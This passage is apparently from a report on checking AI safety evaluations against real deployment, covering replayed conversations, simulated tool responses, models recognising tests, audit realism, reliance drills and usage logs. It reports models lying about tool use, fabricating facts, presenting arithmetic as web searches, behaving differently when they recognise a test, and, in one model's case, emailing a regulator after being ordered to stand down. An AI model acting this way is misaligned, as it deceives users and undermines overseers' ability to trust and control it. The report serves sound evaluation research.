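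### Replaying real conversations

Instead of inventing users, a company that already has millions of them can reuse what they wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a new model. There are five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without information that identifies the users. Cut each one off just after a message from the user.
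2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated system search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Settle the list of categories and the grading instructions, then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

In a random sample of conversations, situations come up about as often as real users create them. A random sample is therefore suited to supporting claims about how often something happens, which are the hardest kind to support. Replaying a single incident, such as the one in July 2026, can't show how often agents get into that situation.

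Williams and colleagues tested the replay method on three releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). In three of the six cases the prompts got wrong, they had produced no extremist content from either the old model or the new one, so they predicted no change.

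This is encouraging, but 13 cases is a small sample, and nobody could have picked them out in advance because the real changes were known only after release. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the replays were right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, that each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66). A forecast of no change is hard to beat when rates change little, though the replays were closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

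Three categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast predicted that this behaviour would become less common, but it became three times as common, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. However, the replays correctly forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which assuming no change would have missed.

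OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The team registered only its first forecasts before the release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The original forecasts beat the difficult prompts in seven of nine categories, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

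### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't treat the model the way the real product does. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. Since the model and the conversations were then the right ones, any remaining error had to come from the replay environment. The full error is the product of two ratios:

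real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in own replay) × (rate in own replay / forecast).

The first ratio is the error due to the environment, and the second is the error due to the change in conversations. Without any environment error, the largest miss in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight (21/2.5) for calculator hacking. This is plausible because the behaviour depends on how a browser tool responds. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the environment's software and the real product's, which they say they have since fixed.

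Agents that write code depend on tools far more, since a single job can involve hundreds of commands. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the response to each command, and tested this method on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using coding agents. Another model compared a real run with a simulated one and judged which was real. At first, it chose the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to live services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

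A convincing response may still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a program passed its tests when it would really have failed them, the judge may notice nothing odd, but the agent will never have a failure to hide. A better check is to compare rates of misbehaviour in simulation with the real ones. Williams and colleagues did this by replaying GPT-5.4 on records of its own work, and the rates were close. The simulator has no real response to copy when an agent does something the original run never tried, so it is less reliable for these actions, which are often the ones a safety evaluator most wants to see.

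### What one reply can't show

In a replay, the user's last message is fixed and the new model answers it once. The user never reads the answer, so she can't accept it, challenge it or come back the next day with a riskier request because the first one went well. Overreliance consists of what people do after they get an answer, so a replay can measure how often a model gives false information but not how often users believe it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated further turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But their categories describe the model's behaviour, so we can learn little from this result about how users behave.

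People also change what they ask for. Somebody who used the old model to edit her emails may let the new one send them. Last month's conversations contain few such requests because the old model couldn't carry them out. The ChatGPT sample also underrepresents workplaces because it left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

A sample of old conversations will usually miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in ten million, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten every day. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for this in the calculation. That could help with rare failures in familiar situations, but it couldn't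 produce situations missing from the old conversations.

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using the WildChat replays, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected by chance but not good enough to settle a close decision.

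### Recognising a test

An agent that realises it is being tested may, like people in experiments, behave the way it thinks the evaluator wants. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how others oversee it.

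| Measure | Real use | Replayed use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy calls the record a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The reasoning discusses oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

By all three measures, replayed conversations looked much like real ones, which is unsurprising because everything except the last reply was real. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, which is the easiest case. A newer model would see earlier replies that it might not have written, and could take them as a clue that the conversation is a replay.

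Spotting a test when asked is different from remarking on it unprompted. SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability, has an obvious format, and the separate copy recognised every record as a test, but the model never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning while doing the tasks. It may not have noticed, may have noticed without writing it down, or may have correctly concluded that the test was about programming. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to spot a test when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. For SWE-Bench those bounds are 0% and 100%, so they don't show how often the model was aware.

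None of these measures shows whether recognising a test changes what the agent does. It also isn't enough to compare runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because a crude scenario may both make the agent suspicious and make the right choice obvious.

A fairer way to find out would be to vary a clue and nothing else. Suppose an agent processes invoices, and in half of the runs, chosen at random, the folder is called "test_case_14" instead of "March". Say that the share of runs in which the agent recognises a test rises from 10% to 90%, and the share in which it approves a forbidden payment falls from 12% to 2%. If the folder's name affects the agent only by giving the test away, then

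effect of recognition = change in behaviour / change in recognition = (2 − 12) / (90 − 10) = −0.125.

Recognising the test would cut forbidden payments by 12.5 percentage points, from about 13% to under 1%, so the result with the obvious folder name would be badly misleading. If the payments had fallen only from 12% to 11%, the agent would have recognised the test just as often but behaved almost the same. In practice, the answer would be less exact because an evaluator would have to estimate recognition from the imperfect measures above.

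### Making tests harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to remove such clues from automated audits, in which one model invents a scenario step by step and plays everyone the target model deals with. Before each step, the auditing model drafted four versions. A copy of the target model criticised each draft twice, then picked the one most like real use. To measure the effect, the researchers showed the target model a finished audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The share of audits judged more realistic rose from 10% to 26% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All three remain far below the 50% expected if audits seemed as realistic as real conversations.

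Putting the target inside the software that a real coding agent uses also helped, raising Sonnet 4.6's figure on coding tasks from 9% to 21%. Using both techniques worked better than using either alone.

The more realistic audits also found different misbehaviour. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the original audits had been drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. The realistic audits never put it in that position. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the original audits but went along with some of them when they came up during routine work.

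These changes aren't a clean measure of evaluation awareness, because the scenarios changed along with the clues. The scenarios also drifted from what the researchers had set out to test, especially with GPT-5.5. Only about 9% of that model's criticisms of the drafts reflected the purpose of the audit, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. An evaluator testing whether an agent will bypass an approval rule could end up with a realistic office scenario in which no approval is ever needed.

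Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing power to run longer audits that could go back and try other approaches. The worst behaviour in these audits was more worrying than anything the realistic audits typically produced, but the scenarios were easier to recognise as tests. Longer audits are therefore better for finding out whether an agent can misbehave at all. An evaluator who suspects that an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test has more reason to choose realistic audits.

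## Checking a measure in the field

An evaluator can find out whether a test's results hold in the field only by measuring the same thing there, however realistic the test looks. OpenAI did this when it compared its forecasts with real conversations after each release. Researchers have rarely checked tests of people using AI this way, partly because they have to collect the field data themselves.

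### What would count as failure

Suppose a laboratory test measures the share of an AI assistant's wrong answers that people accept. An insurer then measures the same share among its own staff for two assistants, and again for one of them with a warning label.

| | Laboratory | Insurer's office |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 30% | 12% |
| Assistant B | 40% | 16% |
| Assistant B with a warning | 28% | 18% |

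The laboratory rates are all too high, so the test does not accurately predict how many errors will get through. It still ranks A ahead of B, which is all the insurer needs to choose between them. More seriously, the test gets the direction of the warning's effect wrong. The warning helped in the laboratory but did slight harm in the office, perhaps because staff assumed that any answer without one was safe. The test also misranks B with a warning, which came first in the laboratory and last in the office.

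Almost any test will agree with field observations in some respect, so the evaluator should say beforehand whether she claims it will match them in ranking, direction or rate, and how large an error she would tolerate.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 16% and 18%, the insurer would need about 5,500 wrong answers for each version. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, someone would have to check about 550,000 answers per version to find them. Using the same grader in both places doesn't solve this problem, because a mistake it makes in both won't show up as a difference.

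Researchers have proposed or used four designs for collecting such data:

| Design | Results so far | What it can capture | Main cost | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field testing over several sessions | A small pilot | Overreliance, and diffusion of responsibility if researchers vary who else is checking | Recruiting people and annotating their sessions | People know they are in a study |
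| Reliance drills in live work | None, only a proposal | The same two | Staff time and some risk of harm | People may become warier or avoid the tool |
| Usage logs | Large studies of coding agents | Reliance, and workarounds that leave a trace | Little per record, but access is restricted | Small, unless people think about who reads the logs |
| Long-term panels or observation sites | Some workplace studies, but none yet from the FRAME proposal | Workarounds and rework, and the other two if the design includes colleagues | Months or years of people's time | People notice habits that they have to report |

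### Field testing and ARIA

In the field tests that Schwartz and colleagues describe, hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system over days or weeks. Researchers control part of the setting, assign people to conditions at random and record what they do. Repeated sessions can show how people adapt to a system, which a single session can't. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people commonly see these tests as slow and expensive.

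NIST has tried a much smaller version in ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The pilot included field testing, model testing with fixed prompts, and red teaming, in which people try to make the system break its rules. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025). The applications planned meals, planned trips or discussed TV series without giving away the plot. *Branching Out*, by Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), presents scores for three of the applications, using questionnaires from 51 red teamers and only 19 field testers.

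The meal planner looked much riskier with fixed prompts than in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems, that the application may handle automated single prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. Missed problems could explain why the field testers' own answers gave a risk score of 2.03 out of 10, compared with 3.56 from the annotators. But they don't fully explain the difference between the two tests, because the annotators also saw less risk in the field than with fixed prompts.

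The application's overall score was still the 6.30 from the fixed prompts, because the pilot used the highest score from the three levels. A field result could therefore raise an application's overall score but never lower it. This may be prudent for a warning, but evaluators can't tell from the overall score whether the fixed prompts exaggerated the risk.

The pilot also can't show whether fixed prompts rank systems correctly. The meal planner scored worst with fixed prompts and the TV application scored worst in field testing, but NIST warns against comparing the two systems because they did different tasks. The scores also have no uncertainty estimates.

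For overreliance, the pilot recorded testers' attitudes and intentions by asking whether they trusted the application, whether they could rely on it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. NIST could measure overreliance more closely by counting the testers who planned to act on information that annotators had found to be false. Testers may have missed some faults. Their answers about whether the TV application had revealed spoilers gave the lowest possible risk score, 0, while annotators scored it 3.26 for breaking its rules. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. However, the annotators' question also covered withholding harmless information, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing.

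NIST has published results only for the pilot, which it reported in November 2025, and its *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page lists materials only for the pilot. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept, and ARIA is not a certification programme. NIST mentions effects on the workforce only as a possible extension, so ARIA probably would not cover workarounds and diffusion of responsibility at work until that extension is added.

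### Errors planted in live work

A reliance drill tests whether people rely too much on AI by planting a mistake in the AI output they use in their ordinary work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose the method in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. An organisation would choose the mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm afterwards and help people who had relied on the AI too much. They also outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results from it or from any drill.

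Hunter and colleagues' main example is an AI tool that drafts doctors' replies to patients. As a drill, the tool would include a small but medically important error in about one email in 1,000. The email system would block sending during the drill, so the patient would never receive the error. Doctors could suspend drills if something urgent came up. Some settings are too dangerous for any live drill, so Hunter and colleagues would test people in nuclear command only in a separate training environment.

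The block stops the email, but a doctor who believed the error could repeat it to her next patient. The software would have to correct her immediately.

Drills this rare keep errors about as scarce as they are in ordinary work, which laboratory studies seldom do. But they produce too few results to measure any one person's performance precisely. A doctor who handles 12,000 drafts a year would get about 12 drills. If she caught nine of the errors, the 95% confidence interval for her success rate would run from about 47% to 91%. A hospital with 100 such doctors would have 1,200 results, enough to estimate the group's rate fairly precisely.

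Hunter and colleagues would flag a doctor as potentially over-reliant after she misses a single AI error. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem one would solve better alone. A miss is some evidence of this if doctors almost never make that mistake unaided. It isn't evidence that she checks too little, since even a doctor who checks optimally misses some errors.

The result also depends on what kind of mistake the investigators plant. In one demonstration, Hunter and colleagues told a language model to give a false diagnosis and make its explanation "as convincing as possible". Doctors might catch fewer of these errors than of the tool's ordinary ones, so a hospital would do better to reuse mistakes the tool has made. It could also separate errors by how a reader might find them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study with 20 participants,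 planted eight defects in an AI system's data analysis. Five were stated in the text, while people could find the other three only by checking a claim against its evidence. A reviewer who caught only the first kind would probably be reading carefully but not checking the evidence.

Drills may change the behaviour they measure. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff will become anxious, reject good advice, or switch to unmonitored AI tools from the internet. If they switched tools, a test of overreliance would have created a workaround. People may also get better at the test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised a coding agent on tasks that included silent defects, and the quality of their oversight improved in the second round. The improvement may have come from practice with the tasks or from greater suspicion, and either could occur with drills. A hospital could compare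 doctors' first drills with their later ones. If doctors caught many more errors in the later drills, only the first would be a fair guide to how doctors perform in hospitals that don't run drills.

The hospital could also use drills to test, during live work, for the diffusion of responsibility that the loan officer test was suggested to measure. It would tell some doctors, chosen at random, that a colleague would also read the email.

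### Counting oversight in usage logs

Companies that sell AI agents already record far more behaviour than any field test could. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.)

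Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, and a good reason not to measure oversight by approvals alone. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Interruptions also don't always mean that someone caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or add missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these proportions also held for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

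Interruptions are also a small share of people's objections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. An evaluator who counted only interruptions would have missed about nine-tenths of the objections.

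Developers' edits are just as ambiguous. When the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of the lines it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean that the agent's output was better or that developers scrutinized it less. Code from sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything also had about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line, which makes better output a less convincing explanation. This doesn't prove that developers scrutinized the code less, since they may delegate different kinds of work in those sessions.

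Logs can also leave out whole sessions. In Baumann and colleagues' automated ratings, recorded sessions averaged 73.2 out of 100 for success. They calculate that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and never recorded, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. Oversight can also happen before there is anything to approve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work.

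Changes to the product can change what a count means. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs, so users get fewer approval requests. If manual approvals fell by half after a company turned this on, its engineers might still be as careful as before. Logs are therefore most useful for checking the direction of a change over a period when the product stays the same. To check a measure of diffusion of responsibility, an evaluator would also need a record of who else could have reviewed the work.

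### Rework, abandonment and shifted burdens

Some of the extra work AI creates falls on people who never use it. Suppose an AI tool saves each of ten writers three hours a week, but two editors each spend ten more hours correcting the drafts. The writers' logs show 30 hours saved, but the office as a whole saves only ten. Supervising AI can also burden its users in a way that is easy to miss. Most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found supervising agents demanding, even when their workload had fallen.

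*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes recording such effects through FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation. Standing panels would do realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems. The software would log whether panel members used the AI, overrode it or went back to their old way of working. Members would also report when they got confused, gave up or found a way round a problem. Repeated rounds could show whether they came to defer to the AI. Sponsors could pay for panels of specialists, such as qualified nurses.

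FRAME is still a proposal, and the formulas for its measures aren't settled. Its researchers would recreate a workplace's tasks and constraints online instead of observing workplaces or using employers' data. This protects employees' privacy and lets many organisations share the cost, but a nurse on an online panel can't fall behind on a real ward. A panel of only writers would also miss the editors' extra 20 hours. FRAME's results would therefore need to be checked in the field.

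The researchers at Urbanside watched radiologists for ten months, long enough to see how the radiologists fitted the AI into their routines. A permanent observation site inside a workplace could repeat the same counts every few months and follow a document from the writer to the editor to the client. It would be expensive, and staff might work more carefully while being watched. It would also need to follow people who stopped using the tool, because if only satisfied users remained, the average rating would rise even though the tool hadn't improved.

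### Consent, privacy and discipline

Keeping an observation natural can mean telling the people observed less about it. In the Dutch barcode study, an ethics committee allowed observers to mislead nurses mildly about what the observers were recording. A drill goes further because it plants false information in someone's work. Hiding the whole programme might give the most natural results, but doctors who don't know about drills can't suspend them in an emergency. It seems better to tell staff that drills will happen and keep only the timing secret.

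Consent requires the freedom to refuse, which is hard to give when an employer is asking. Refusals also affect the results. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors agree to take part and catch 80% of planted errors. The other 40 might have caught none or all of them, so the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. An evaluator should report this range and not make drills compulsory just to narrow it. Patients and clients have an interest too, because a drill may delay their email and a log may contain their details.

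Privacy limits what researchers can verify. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the sessions, so they relied on Claude to classify them. Baumann and colleagues could compare their automated labels with human judgments because the developers had chosen to publish their sessions. But those developers were early adopters working on public code, and they may have behaved differently because strangers could read their sessions. A company could combine the two approaches by counting events across all its users and asking a small, varied group for permission to read their sessions.

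Disciplining staff over their results is the greatest threat to the measurements. Hunter and colleagues suggest a warning for someone who fails a drill and a training course for someone who keeps failing. These steps are mild, but a manager could use the same records in an appraisal. Staff would then have good reason to hide their use of AI, just as nurses have reason to scan spare barcodes when managers punish overrides.

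An employer can reasonably object that it can't ignore a doctor who repeatedly endangers patients. It could measure the group and assess individual doctors separately. Independent researchers would hold the drill results and give managers only group rates, except in cases of immediate danger, and everyone would know about that exception in advance. If the employer wanted to assess one doctor, it would do so openly, with enough cases to be fair to her.

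### Correcting for a known gap

When a field check isn't possible, an evaluator can allow for the likely gap. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation, p, by a safety factor, n:

estimated failure rate in deployment = p × n.

Evaluators would multiply the failure rate in simulation by a factor, using a small one for a well-validated simulation of a simple setting and a larger one for a complex setting. If agents failed in 2% of simulated runs and the evaluator chose a factor of 5, she would plan for a 10% failure rate in the field.

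The factor reflects her confidence in the simulation rather than a measured gap, so 10% is better treated as a cautious allowance than as a forecast. The formula would also turn a simulated rate of 30% into an impossible 150%, and leave a rate of zero at zero whatever the factor. If 300 runs produced no failures, she could start from the upper confidence limit of about 1% and plan for 5%.

A single factor can correct only the rate. If she multiplies every system's result by 5, their ranking and the direction of every change stay the same. The insurer's warning label would still be misleading.

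An evaluator with field data can calculate a correction factor by dividing the field result by the test result, but that factor may not hold elsewhere. In NIST's pilot, the annotators' scores give a factor of 4.25 for the travel planner and 0.57 for the meal planner. Applying the travel planner's factor to the meal planner would predict a field score of about 27 on a scale with a maximum of 10. These are risk scores from small samples, not failure rates, but they show that even whether to adjust a test result up or down may differ between applications.

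Two workplaces using the same tool can also need different corrections. Suppose nurses miss 10% of an AI tool's errors on calm shifts and 30% on busy ones, but a laboratory test reproduces only calm conditions.

| | Busy shifts | Errors missed | Factor needed to correct the laboratory's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80% | 26% | 2.6 |
| Hospital B | 20% | 14% | 1.4 |

Applying hospital A's factor to hospital B would give an estimate of 26%, almost twice the true rate. A better approach is to measure the miss rate separately for calm and busy shifts, then weight the two rates by how often each kind of shift occurs at hospital B. This works if, at both hospitals, the tool makes similar mistakes and nurses on busy shifts miss the same share of them. If a pharmacist at hospital B also reads every order, the nurses there may check less because they expect her to catch mistakes, but she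 may also catch many of the errors they miss. Only data from hospital B could show which effect is larger.

Adding detail to the simulation doesn't remove this problem. Reid and colleagues point out that as a simulation becomes more complex, it can look more like real workplaces in general while becoming harder to match to any particular one. An evaluator who wants a rate for hospital B will still need some observations from there, and should repeat them when the tool or the staffing changes.
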